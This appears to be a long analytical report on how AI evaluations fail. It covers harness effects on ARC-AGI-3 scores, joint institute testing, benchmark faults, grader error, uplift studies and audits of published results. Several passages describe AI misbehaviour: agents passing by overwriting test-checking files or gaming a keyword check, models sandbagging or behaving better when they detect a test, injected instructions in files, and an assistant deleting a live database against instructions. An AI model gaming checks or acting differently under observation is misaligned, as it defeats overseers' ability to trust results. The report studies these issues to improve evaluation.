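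The collection has since grown too large for that arrangement. It had more than 90 tests by September 2025, and the UK AI Security Institute now advertises over 200 ready-made tests for Inspect. Generality Labs, a London nonprofit, now maintains Inspect Evals and no longer accepts code for new tests. According to its *inspect-evals 0.30.0* page, contributors keep the code themselves and list their tests in a register. The maintainers used to enforce a code-quality checklist. According to Inspect Evals' *Technical Contribution Guide*, they have moved it to a template for new tests, where contributors can use it to review their own work.

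A register can grow without overloading its maintainers, but a listing is weaker evidence of quality than acceptance under the old rules. Users should read a listed test's code and some of its logs before relying on it. The maintainers are stricter about fault reports, which must include logs that demonstrate the fault. They use these logs to judge the fault's severity and cause.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has also produced an Engineering Playbook. It described the playbook as one of the evaluation tools shown when the international network of institutes met in Seoul in July 2026.

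### One format for results

Evaluation harnesses such as Inspect and HELM save results in different formats, so anyone comparing runs of the same benchmark across them first has to work out which entries correspond. Every Eval Ever, an open project, addresses this with a schema (a fixed list of named fields for describing a run) and a public repository of records that follow it. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that takes its run data from Every Eval Ever and displays results alongside information about the model and the benchmark.

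A record can hold the overall score and the results on individual questions. One field gives the evaluator's relationship to the developer (first-party, third-party or collaborative). Others hold the settings used to generate the model's answers, including the prompt template, maximum answer length, reasoning setting, and the temperature and top-p values, which control randomness.

Converters exist for Inspect, HELM and lm-eval-harness. A converter copies each item from a harness's log into the matching field of a shared format, so a temperature of 0.7 appears in the same field whichever harness recorded it. It cannot recover a setting that nobody recorded, and published results often omit settings.

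Inconsistent names also cause problems. Reuel and colleagues found a single model listed as "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" and "OpenAI GPT-4" in different sources. Every Eval Ever leaves it to later users to merge such duplicates, and *Evaluation Cards* adds a layer that does so. Benchmark names can be equally imprecise. In one example, a score of 0.994 for GPT-5 on "MATH" is one testing firm's published figure for accuracy on the advanced section of MATH-500, a smaller benchmark.

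The repository is large enough to be useful. Reuel and colleagues applied their system to about 102,000 results on 5,816 models, contributed by 30 organisations. But if the institute and the university used different prompts, a common format reveals that difference without removing it.

### Testing on data that developers never see

In sequestered testing, a neutral body holds the test questions and runs the models itself to keep the questions out of training data. NIST (2026) launched such a programme, AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), in July.

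In AITE, data providers submit an original dataset that nobody else can obtain, along with a task to perform on it, and model providers submit models. A hospital group, for instance, might supply unpublished X-rays and the task of finding fractures. NIST would run each model on the X-rays, score all the models in the same way and publish the results with a measure of uncertainty. The hospital group would learn which model reads its X-rays best, and no developer could have trained a model on them.

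AITE's design is plausible, but the programme is still very small and has almost no track record. It started with three tests and results from one model, and NIST will accept only a very limited number of additions in the first phase. NIST eventually wants hundreds of tests, full automation and enough security to hold sensitive government data. The timing depends on NIST's capacity and on how many organisations take part.

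Secrecy also prevents outside researchers from inspecting the X-rays and finding any fractures the hospital has labelled wrongly. NIST does not specify in its overview whether a company must hand over the model itself or can let NIST query it over a network. Developers of the most valuable models rarely let the files leave their control, but querying a model over a network would send the questions to the developer's computers.

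The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that runs a series of puzzle benchmarks called ARC-AGI, tests frontier models on hidden tasks through the developers' own services and requires developers to agree not to keep the data. ARC Prize acknowledges in its testing policy that some tasks may still leak, so it calls this set "semi-private". It watches for changes in the gap between scores on public and hidden tasks and releases a new version of the benchmark about once a year.

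### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3, the latest version, also shows how much a harness can change a result. It consists of simple turn-based games without instructions, so a model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. The score depends on how few actions the model needs compared with people. ARC Prize tested GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. The model scored 70.3% with the standard harness and 100% with one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to the ARC Prize announcement quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

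The two harnesses differ in what they preserve between moves. The standard harness keeps the model's visible notes but not its hidden reasoning, so a model that infers that red tiles open doors may have to infer it again unless it writes this down. The other harness, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, preserves the hidden reasoning and also uses compaction, which means summarising a conversation that has grown too long.

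ARC Prize added the second harness after a dispute. In July 2026, OpenAI argued in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* that the official harness made its models look worse than they were. The harness discarded a model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction, as it does in ChatGPT, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. ARC Prize replied that it leaves provider-specific settings out of its official scores to keep comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

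Since September, ARC Prize has published scores from both the standard harness and the adapter. It explains in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the harness is for comparing models through the same minimal interface, while the adapter is for measuring how well a model performs with the memory features its developer designed for it. GPT-6.2 Astra's 70.3% on the harness is therefore the figure to compare with rivals' scores, and its 100% with the adapter is closer to what a customer would get. An evaluator looking for dangerous capabilities would want the adapter score, because an attacker has no reason to switch the memory features off.

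The choice of harness also affects which model ranks first. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives standard scores for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. ARC Prize's *Results* page gives the other score for each. The page doesn't label the harness, but its figures for other models match their adapter runs.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
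| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 54.9% | 98.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Fable 5.2 leads by 11 points on the standard harness and trails GPT-6.2 Astra slightly with the adapter. All five models score above 97% with the adapter, so the benchmark is saturated in that setup, but their scores still differ widely on the standard harness. The small differences in the right-hand column mean little because ARC Prize bases each score on a single run. Even ARC Prize, whose public policy is unusually detailed, does not seem to follow it exactly. The policy caps the cost of a run at $10,000, but ARC Prize put the cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's standard result at $24,200.

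When GPT-6 Astra showed a similar gap in September, The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* wrongly credited the higher score to the software. The adapter contains no knowledge of the games and mostly lets the model keep its own reasoning. GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same memory features in OpenAI's July experiment and reached only 38.3%, though on the public games, which are harder.

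When people build a harness for a particular game, however, much of the skill behind the model's score can be theirs. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-made harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*.

### Wrong questions and shared bugs

With a common harness and full logs, another team can repeat a run and read what happened at each step, even if the questions don't test what they are meant to test. AISI introduces its Sally-Anne example as a test of whether a model can infer false beliefs, but neither of the two sample questions in the documentation requires that. One, about a pair of boots, tests memory. In the other, Hannah moves a sweater to the pantry, and the model has to say where she will look for it. She knows it is in the pantry because she put it there, so the model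 has no false belief to infer.

Such questions may well belong in the dataset, because psychologists use them as controls alongside real false-belief questions. But a model that doesn't understand false belief could answer both, and Inspect would mark it correct every time, so people would have to read the questions to notice the problem.

Bugs in the harness are harder to see, because evaluators rarely read its code. The UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-ai 0.3.224* (2026), released in May, was still labelled "beta", and Inspect's developers often fix bugs. According to the Institute's changelog, they have fixed one that let an agent's commands bypass transcript recording. When an evaluator read a log back, another left out samples that the program had added during the run. A third dropped records of sandbox activity when several tasks ran together.

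Because of faults like these, an evaluator who searched the logs for cheating would have missed any commands the harness had failed to record, and one who recalculated a score from an incomplete set of samples could have got a different figure. It is unclear whether these faults changed any published results. Evaluators who noted which version of Inspect they used can at least work out which runs to repeat.

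Apollo Research argues for pooling effort on one robust tool. Everyone who updates a shared tool benefits from a single repair, but a bug in it also affects all its users. Two institutes that both use Inspect could therefore rerun a sample of the test in a second harness and investigate any difference in the results. This would take extra work, particularly for agent tests, which are hard to convert. If the whole field settled on Inspect, as Apollo hopes, there might be no well-maintained second harness left.

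## Repeated tests and the data used to check them

When a second team runs the same test, the gap between the two results shows how much the score depends on who ran it. Government institutes have held three joint testing exercises since 2024, and academics have examined popular tests for faults. Both groups found errors large enough to change a reader's conclusions about a model.

### Three institutes test one model

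In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, on public benchmarks. They knew that some of the benchmarks were probably saturated, but used them because they wanted to study the testing process. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, all three teams showed the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step. The model scored 96.4% in the US team's test, 94.8% in the UK team's and 89.9% in the Singapore team's, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*.

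The teams then shared their code and read transcripts together. They traced the differences to how the software extracted the final answer from the model's text and to the limit on how much the model could write. After the corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%. The US and UK teams had reported uncertainties of about half a point. Such figures account for chance but not for mistakes in the setup, which had lowered Singapore's score by more than six points.

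On SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, the teams deliberately worded their prompts differently. They measured performance with F1, which combines how much of the model's answer is correct with how much of the correct answer it gave. The US team asked for step-by-step reasoning and spent extra time improving its instructions, and it got 82.7. Singapore and the UK used basic instructions and got 77.5 and 73.3. Nobody had made an error this time, but if a government had set a threshold of 80, the model would have reached it in the US test and missed it in the other two. The institutes found it more informative to report a range of scores across prompting strategies.

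The teams could explain these gaps within weeks because they had an open model, short answers and access to one another's code. Someone comparing two companies' published scores usually lacks the code and the logs.

### The exercise on agents

Singapore, Japan and the UK led a second exercise, on whether results change with the language of the test. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes describes it in *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). Nine members of the Network, not including the United States, took part in the third exercise, on agents. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report its results in two strands in *International Joint Testing Exercise*.

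Singapore led the strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which tested two models on 156 tasks in each of nine languages, with simulated tools. Some tasks were openly harmful requests, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless requests, but a file the agent had to read contained a malicious instruction. The larger model behaved safely in about 46% of tasks on average and the smaller one in about 23%.

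Singapore ran the main tests and the other institutes graded transcripts in their own languages, so the exercise can't show how far two independent teams would differ on an agent test. It did reveal a problem of construct validity, because the pass rate didn't distinguish caution from incompetence. On the leakage tasks, the smaller model's pass rate was 8 percentage points higher in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team read the transcripts and concluded that the models were worse at using the tools in Farsi, so they often failed to finish the harmful action. The team expects the models to become less safe in Farsi as they become more capable.

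In the cybersecurity strand, the UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office tested two open models on Cybench, which has 40 professional-level hacking challenges, and on the easier Intercode, which has 79. They allowed ten attempts per challenge and changed one setting at a time. Rewording the instructions or removing a tool made little difference, but raising the temperature made one model perform worse. Seah and colleagues identify that model as Model E in their analysis but as Model F in their key findings, so anyone who reads only the findings would adjust the wrong model.

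Doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million produced almost no extra successes. This result won't transfer to newer models such as GPT-6.2 Astra, which typically used far more than 5 million tokens on Zero Energy. Seah and colleagues recommend using a comparable model to work out a suitable limit before each evaluation.

Their most useful finding was that broken test environments may have caused some of the failures. A keyword search of the Intercode logs found signs of infrastructure faults in 40% of one model's failed attempts and 13% of the other's. In one challenge, the agent had to download a file, but the test machine could not reach the website, and both models failed all ten times. In another, the instructions called a file "encrypt.txt" when its name was "encrypt.py", and Seah and colleagues blame this error for four failures in ten attempts. A keyword match doesn't prove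 that the fault caused the failure, and a stronger model might have found a way round it. Still, anyone who saw only the success rates would have attributed all these failures to the models.

### How far chance can move a score

Even a test without faults gives a somewhat different score each time. In the virology example, a score of 60% on 50 questions had a margin of about 14 percentage points either way. That margin is for a 95% interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction. The standard error measures how much the score would typically vary with another sample of similar questions, and here it is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 50), or about 7 percentage points.

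Comparing two models is harder because both scores are uncertain. For two independent runs like this one, the standard error of the difference is √2 times that of a single run, so the margin of error is about 19 points. If one model scores 60% and another 75% on separate sets of 50 tasks, the two could be equally good. Halving the margin takes four times as many tasks.

Evaluators can compare two models more precisely by giving both the same tasks and comparing the results task by task. If one model passes 30 of 50 tasks and the other passes 38, treating the runs as independent gives a difference of 16 percentage points with a margin of error of about 18, which is inconclusive. But if the models disagree on only ten tasks, and the stronger one passes nine of those, the margin of error falls to about 12 points and the lead is probably real. Evaluators can't make this calculation when only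 the totals are published.

Repeating every task also helps, up to a point. If a model has a 90% chance of passing each of 25 tasks and a 30% chance of passing each of 25 others, its score from one run has a margin of error of about 14 points. Averaging five runs reduces the margin to about 10, and averaging ten reduces it to about 9. More runs cannot bring it below about 8, because the 50 tasks are only a sample of those the evaluator could have written. The institutes saw a similar pattern in the cybersecurity strand, where uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off.

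According to AISI, the members of the international network agreed in 2025 that evaluators should include uncertainty estimates in their results. These estimates are easy to calculate, but they don't account for mistakes in the setup, as Singapore's first GSM8K score showed.

### Agents that succeed only some of the time

Each model in the cybersecurity strand had mixed results on about half of the Intercode tasks, passing on some attempts and failing on others. An average score does not show this variation. An agent could average 60% by passing the same 60% of tasks every time or by having a 60% chance of passing each task, and the difference matters particularly to a company that wants to leave the agent unsupervised.

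Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues measured the difference in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) by testing 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran every task five times on two benchmarks: GAIA, a set of 165 tasks involving web research and files, and the airline part of τ-bench, a customer service simulation. They set the randomness to zero where they could, so the remaining variation came largely from technical causes such as server load. In further runs, they reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail at random.

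Their measure of consistency is the average of (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks, where *p* is the share of the five runs in which the agent passed the task. A task scores 1 if the agent always passes or always fails it, but only 0.04 if the agent passes three times out of five. An agent that never succeeds therefore gets a perfect score, so the measure is useful only alongside accuracy. With five runs, the score also can't be zero, and an agent whose results were coin tosses would average about 0.2.

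Accuracy improved much faster than reliability over the 24 months. Overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely changed on GAIA. Most models still performed well when a tool broke, but several did worse when the researchers rephrased a request. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues think this may be because larger models have more ways to approach a task. Newer models were better at estimating how likely they were to have succeeded.

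The newest models tested were from the generation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, so it is unclear whether the autumn 2026 models are more reliable. Rabanser and colleagues also used one harness per benchmark and only 26 airline tasks. Outside readers found a mistake in the consistency calculation in an earlier version of their paper.

### Tests that reward doing nothing

Rabanser and colleagues used 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because earlier research had found errors in the other 24, such as wrong answers in the key and ambiguous instructions. Such faults are not unusual in agent benchmarks. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, examined ten popular ones for two kinds of fault. A benchmark lacks task validity if an agent can complete a task without the ability it is meant to test, or can't complete it despite having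 that ability. It lacks outcome validity if its scoring accepts failures or rejects successes. Seven had problems with task validity, seven with outcome validity, and all ten had weaknesses in how they reported results.

Some of the faults were large:

- **τ-bench.** In 38% of the airline tasks, the customer asks for something impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The scoring checks that the booking database has not changed, so an agent that does nothing passes them all. Its 38% beat an agent built on GPT-4o.
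- **SWE-Lancer.** This benchmark sets freelance programming jobs. An agent could overwrite the files that checked its work and score 100% without completing a job.
- **KernelBench.** The scoring checked code for graphics chips on too narrow a range of inputs, and overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 points.
- **OSWorld.** Websites had changed since the benchmark came out, which broke 13 of the 46 tasks in the Chrome browser section. This understated one agent's score on that section by 28 points.

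Zhu and colleagues turned their findings into a checklist and tried it on CVE-Bench, a hacking benchmark. One task was to attack a database by making it pause, and the scoring checked for the word "SLEEP" in the database's log. Agents could pass by putting the word anywhere in a query, even if the database didn't pause. Fixing the benchmark's faults reduced overestimation by 33 points.

These results date from July 2025, and maintainers may have repaired some of the benchmarks since. The checks are easy enough that developers of new benchmarks have little excuse for skipping them. Running an agent that does nothing takes minutes and would have exposed τ-bench's fault before anyone published a score.

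### Human baselines and expert grades

A do-nothing agent gives evaluators a lower reference point, but people provide a more meaningful one. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science says that human baselines should be statistically robust, which is difficult when the people are expensive. If professional hackers succeed in one of ten attempts on a simulated network, the 95% interval for their success rate runs from about 0.3% to 45%. Even if a model succeeds in three of ten, there are too few attempts to rule out that the professionals are better.

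Many comparisons with people don't have even this much data. Researchers often estimate how long an expert would need and never time one.

Expert grades are a check on the scoring itself. In the joint exercise on agents, two language models graded every transcript as safe or unsafe, and people then graded the same transcripts. The larger model disagreed with the people on 15–36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller one on 23–41%. The models were usually more lenient than the people. For example, when an agent started on a malicious request and then paused to ask a question, people tended to mark a failure, while a model might mark a pass because the agent had not finished.

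Such disagreement can shift the headline figure a long way. Suppose an agent really behaves safely in 40% of tasks, and the automatic grader wrongly passes 25% of the unsafe transcripts and wrongly fails 5% of the safe ones. The grader disagrees with people on 17% of all transcripts, and it reports a safety rate of 53%:

0.40 × 0.95 + 0.60 × 0.25 = 0.53

If the evaluator has measured both error rates on a sample, they can undo the bias by subtracting the false-pass rate and dividing by the difference between the two pass rates:

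(0.53 − 0.25) / (0.95 − 0.25) = 0.40

The overall disagreement rate isn't enough to make the correction, because errors in opposite directions could cancel out. The correction can also fail if the checked sample differs from the rest of the test. In the joint exercise, the French team found that the larger grading model disagreed with people on 10% of fraud tasks and 20% of leakage tasks in French, so an evaluator who had checked only the fraud grades would have been too confident in the leakage grades.

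Human graders also disagreed with one another. The institutes' graders were unsure, for example, whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. The Singapore AI Safety Institute and Korea AI Safety Institute (2026) followed up with a joint test of how agents leak data during routine work, and noted that differing opinions about a task can make both automatic and human grades inconsistent. Disagreement among experts limits how closely any grader can match them, so evaluators should have at least two people independently grade part of the sample.

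### Uplift studies and outcomes in real use

Uplift studies measure what people can do with a model's help, which matters more for misuse than the model's score. Benchmarks are sometimes used in place of these studies. Scale AI's research lead told FedScoop that her team built the chemistry benchmark DualChem partly to study how much uplift a novice could get. But DualChem tests the model's answers without testing whether a novice can follow them. A correct answer could still be useless to someone who doesn't know how to purify a chemical or doesn't realise that the experiment has gone wrong.

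Uplift studies need many participants. Suppose 20 novices with a model and 20 without it attempt a harmless laboratory task that resembles a dangerous one, and 30% of the first group succeed compared with 10% of the second. The difference is 20 points, with a margin of error of about 24, so the model may have had no effect even though the success rate was three times as high with it. With 100 people in each group, the margin would be about 11 points and the same difference would be convincing. But the developer may release a newer model before researchers have recruited and trained 200 people.

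The best validation data would be outcomes in real use, and some exist for ordinary failures. Rabanser and colleagues mention Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a company's live database despite instructions not to, and a New York City chatbot that gave businesses illegal advice. With enough cases like these, researchers could check whether agents that do badly in tests also do badly in real use.

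Very little data exists for checking tests of catastrophic misuse, because attacks that kill many people are rare. Developers add the strongest safeguards to the models that look most dangerous, so a lack of attacks could mean that the test exaggerated the danger or that the safeguards worked. Governments may keep foiled plots secret. Even after an attack, investigators would have to work out whether the attacker could have carried it out without the model.

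A record with no successful attempts also proves less than it seems to. If none of *n* independent attempts succeeds, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is roughly 3/*n*, so a thousand serious attempts without a success would still be compatible with a rate of 0.3%. Nobody has records of a thousand serious attempts to build a biological weapon with a chatbot's help. The same calculation applies in aviation. American regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, and demonstrating that by observation alone would take about three billion hours without such an error. Engineers therefore analyse how each part can fail and combine the results, but nobody can yet break a language model down into parts whose failure rates are known.

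Without such data, evaluators have to infer how AI will behave in the real world from test results. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure that results generalise beyond the settings tested. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that systems of several agents have many more sources of variation than single models.

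### When the model is right and the answer key is wrong

All of these checks assume that the experts know the right answer. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) ran into trouble with this assumption in *TheoPhysEval*. They collected 50 unpublished research calculations from specialists in theoretical physics, with numerical answers that a model could not easily guess. They estimate that a world expert could solve a typical one in about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra, with web search and the usual programming tools, solved 49, and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46.

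The researchers at first thought GPT-6 Astra had got several more problems wrong. When they consulted the specialists who had supplied those problems, they found subtle errors in the specialists' solutions. In every case, the corrected solution matched the model's answer.

GPT-6 Astra failed only one problem, which was to find an equation that produces a given curve. The solution depends partly on wordplay in the question, and no other model solved it either. The researchers also found that two problems did not fully specify which conventions to use, so they accepted answers under any convention the models had chosen.

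Each mistake in the answer key would have lowered the model's score by two points, so three mistakes in the key would have limited a perfect model to 94%. This would hardly matter if the model scored much lower, because its own errors would far outnumber those in the key. When scores are near 100%, the key's errors can make up most of the apparent failures. They can even reverse a ranking, since a model that repeats a common human mistake found in the key can outscore one that answers correctly.

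The correction process can miss mistakes that the model and the specialist share, because people naturally recheck the answers on which a strong model disagrees with the key and leave the rest alone. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that some specialists used AI tools while solving the problems, which makes shared mistakes a little more likely. Specialists who know the model's answer may also persuade themselves that it is correct. It would be safer to have a second specialist solve a random sample of the problems without seeing the model's answer or the first specialist's.

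The scores also call for caution because the test was small and Chandra and colleagues ran each agent once in each setting. The two models differed on three problems, all of which GPT-6 Astra solved and Claude Opus 5.5 missed. If the models were equally good, one or the other would win all three a quarter of the time. The study is much stronger evidence that both are excellent at such calculations than that either is ahead.

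Evaluators of dangerous capabilities should expect the same problem, and they will find it harder to resolve. A physicist can redo a calculation, but a biologist grading a model's plan for growing a virus has only a marking guide and experience to go on. If the model suggests a method that works better than the one in the guide, the grader may mark it wrong, and the evaluation will understate the danger. Checking whether the method works would take a laboratory experiment, which nobody should run for the most dangerous tasks.

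### Models that recognise a test

Models can often tell when they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Agents in the third joint exercise sometimes recognised the test. One made up an identity for an official application, then described the task as an exercise and added that people should use such simulations responsibly. It carried out the harmful task anyway, perhaps because it thought nothing was at stake. Evaluation awareness can therefore make a model look worse than it would be in real use, although most researchers worry that it makes models look better.

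Apollo Research ran an early experiment on this in 2025. Schoen and colleagues edited the reasoning that models write before they act, adding or removing passages about being in a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that this changed how often the models took covert actions. The experiment was important because it changed the awareness directly, whereas a correlation could have had another cause. However, a model may respond differently to inserted text than to reasoning it wrote itself.

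Researchers have since used several methods to measure how well models recognise tests. The simplest is to show a model transcripts and ask which come from tests. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that the model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, where 0.5 is chance. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) reports that on an earlier benchmark of 1,000 transcripts, the best frontier models reached 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work.

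Counting how often models mention being tested gives lower figures, because a model can notice a test without writing about it. Models that don't reason in text before answering mention it less than 1% of the time. Researchers therefore also study models' internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier trained on this activity in six models separated test prompts from ordinary ones with an AUROC above 0.7 in every model. That is well above chance, but the figure comes from whichever layer of each model worked best. A classifier might also pick up on differences in format, such as the tidy layout of exam questions, that don't affect the model's behaviour.

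Recognising a test matters only if the model then behaves differently, and the evidence conflicts on whether it does. Knecht and colleagues found in 2026 that when reasoning models say they are being tested, their behaviour is little affected, according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026). In 2025, Sheshadri and colleagues compared how often models comply with requests when they think they are being watched and when they think they are not. The rates differed by more than one percentage point in only five of 25 models, as *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) notes.

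Aranguri and Bloom found in 2026 that models which mention being tested often behave more safely. Deckenbach and colleagues found the same year that models may behave more safely merely because they learned about evaluations in training, even if they never mention a test. At least one outside evaluator has declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the tests.

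These findings conflict less than they seem to, partly because Knecht and colleagues studied only the awareness that models put into words. An effect absent in 20 models can also be serious in the other five, which matters because a release decision concerns one particular model. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, treats noticing a test and changing behaviour as separate questions, and argues that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which one the researchers measured.

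If a model changes its behaviour when it thinks it is being tested, the error in a propensity result can be large. Suppose a model always behaves well when it thinks it is being tested, but misbehaves 10% of the time when it thinks the situation is real. If it recognises 80% of tests, testers will see misbehaviour in 2% of them. If it also mistakes 20% of real situations for tests, users will see misbehaviour in 8% of real situations, four times the rate in testing. Running more tests would make the 2% estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

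For capability results, *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) warns of a different problem, sandbagging, in which a model that detects a test underperforms on purpose. A high score is still reliable in this respect, because a model can't break into a network during a test unless it has the ability. A low score is more doubtful, especially if the model does better on similar tasks that don't look like tests. Li and colleagues found in 2026 that models are more sensitive to safety evaluations than to capability evaluations, which suggests that sandbagging is the smaller problem for now. Evaluators can also train a model on similar tasks to bring out ability it may have held back, but they have no equally direct way to find out how a model behaves when it is sure that nobody is testing it.

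## What audits of published results show

An audit of published results uses only what evaluators have made public, so it can cover thousands of results. It doesn't need the access to models, questions or logs that rerunning a test or checking its answer key requires. The largest such audit so far is *Evaluation Cards*, from June 2026.

### How the Evaluation Cards audit works

Reuel and colleagues first decided what a good report contains. They searched for papers from 2020 to 2025 that recommend how to evaluate AI, and kept 52 of 748 candidates. Two reviewers extracted 730 recommendations from these papers and sorted them independently, with high agreement. The team also interviewed 12 people at nine organisations who run evaluations or use them in policy work, to learn what they need to know before relying on a score.

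Some of the recommended steps, such as pilot runs, are rarely documented publicly. The audit therefore checks 28 fields, nearly all of which could be filled from published material. An automated pipeline fills them from three sources. Data on test runs come from the shared repository described in *Every Eval Ever* (2026). Descriptions of benchmarks come from Auto-BenchmarkCards, a tool that uses a language model to extract facts from papers and dataset pages. Facts about models, such as release dates, come from public catalogues. Software then matches different names for the same model or benchmark. When the researchers checked samples of 200 by hand, the software had matched 98.3% of model names correctly, but only 77.4% of benchmark names.

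The roughly 102,000 results in the system cover 635 benchmarks, and the system computes four signals from them:

- **Reproducibility.** The system checks for the basic settings needed to repeat a test. For most tests these are the temperature and the maximum length of the model's output. For tests of agents they also include the harness, a plan for the run and the limits on it.
- **Completeness.** This is the share of the 28 fields that are filled in for a benchmark, with part marks for fields that have several items.
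- **Provenance.** The system records whether a score came from the model's developer, an outsider or both together, and whether anyone else reported it.
- **Comparability.** The system flags scores for the same model, benchmark and metric that differ by more than 5% of the metric's range. For a percentage score, that is five points.

### Missing settings and thin documentation

Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic setting. Maximum output length was missing from 95.6% and temperature from 93.9%. No result on an agent benchmark included a plan or limits. Developers documented less than outsiders. In 180 cases where both had reported the same model on the same benchmark, outsiders gave an average of 16.6% of the basic settings and developers gave none.

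A score can be accurate even if the report leaves out a setting. In the institutes' first joint exercise, the American team's GSM8K score would have been just as accurate if the team had never disclosed its limit on output length. But readers could not have worked out why Singapore's first score was lower without knowing the teams' limits.

The 96.5% may also overstate how much evaluators leave out. If a paper gives the temperature in an appendix and someone copies only the score into the repository, the system counts the temperature as missing. Some reasoning models don't let users set a temperature. But the check is lenient, because a result can pass without the exact prompt.

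Audits of the papers themselves found similar gaps, so the repository is unlikely to fully explain them. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined 18,574 academic papers that test language models in fields such as medicine and law. Of the papers available in full, only 18.4% stated when the test took place, and 21.2% of those on reasoning models stated whether reasoning was switched on. About half of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the model tested.

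Gringras and Salahshoor also found that the typical paper tested a model well behind the best one available at the time. That result is less certain because they had to estimate most of the test dates. In the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with a known capability score, the gap was about a third as large.

Agent benchmarks seem worse documented than classical ones. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026), a small pilot, scored papers from 0 to 1 on how much they disclosed about their tests. Papers on agent benchmarks averaged 0.38, compared with 0.66 for papers on classical benchmarks. None of the agent benchmark papers reported costs or fully specified its harness.

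*Evaluation Cards* reports that the median benchmark's documentation was 10.7% complete, or three fields out of 28. This figure mostly measures how many benchmarks the tool Auto-BenchmarkCards has processed. Only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a description from the tool, and a benchmark without one has little chance of a high score. Among the benchmarks on which organisations had tested GPT-5, the 64 with a description were 93% complete and the others 11%. Two-thirds of all the benchmarks lack a description, so the median falls among them. Some of the low scorers may have excellent documentation that the tool has not processed.

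### When two organisations report the same score

Of the 49,865 model-benchmark pairs, 98.2% had results from only one party. That party was often not the model's developer; third parties supplied 87% of the results for GPT-5, for example. The main weakness is therefore the lack of measurements from a second party, more than developers evaluating their own models.

Developers were the only source for 15.1% of results on agent benchmarks and 0.8% of those on safety benchmarks. The second figure offers limited reassurance because the safety benchmarks cover subjects such as toxicity and avoiding harm. The corpus contains no tests that companies or governments keep private.

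Reuel and colleagues give two figures for how often scores reported by different parties differed by more than the 5% threshold. The first counts pairs of model and benchmark. About 900 pairs had results from several parties, and in about 65 of these (7.2%), the scores differed by more than the threshold on at least one metric. The second counts individual metrics and covers only the 181 cases in which several organisations had published a score on the same metric for the same model. The scores differed by more than the threshold in 94 of these cases (51.9%).

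*Evaluation Cards* presents the two figures as equivalent, but they measure different things. Only 181 cases were comparable, so at least 700 of the 900 pairs appear to have had no metric in common and could not count as divergent, whatever their scores. The 51.9% is the better guide to how often organisations disagree when their scores can be compared, though it comes from a small and probably unrepresentative set.

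Some of the disagreement is probably due to chance, because the threshold doesn't account for sampling error. Two runs of a 50-task test can easily differ by more than five points even if both are done without errors.

Chance can't explain the largest gaps. Three organisations' scores for GPT-5 on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%. Errors in matching model names can also make evaluators look less consistent than they are. Hugging Face reported 20.9% for Llama 3.2 on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, while Arcadia Impact reported 61.8%, but Llama 3.2 is a family of models with between 1 billion and 90 billion parameters, so the two organisations may have tested different models.

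### What developers report about chemical and biological tests

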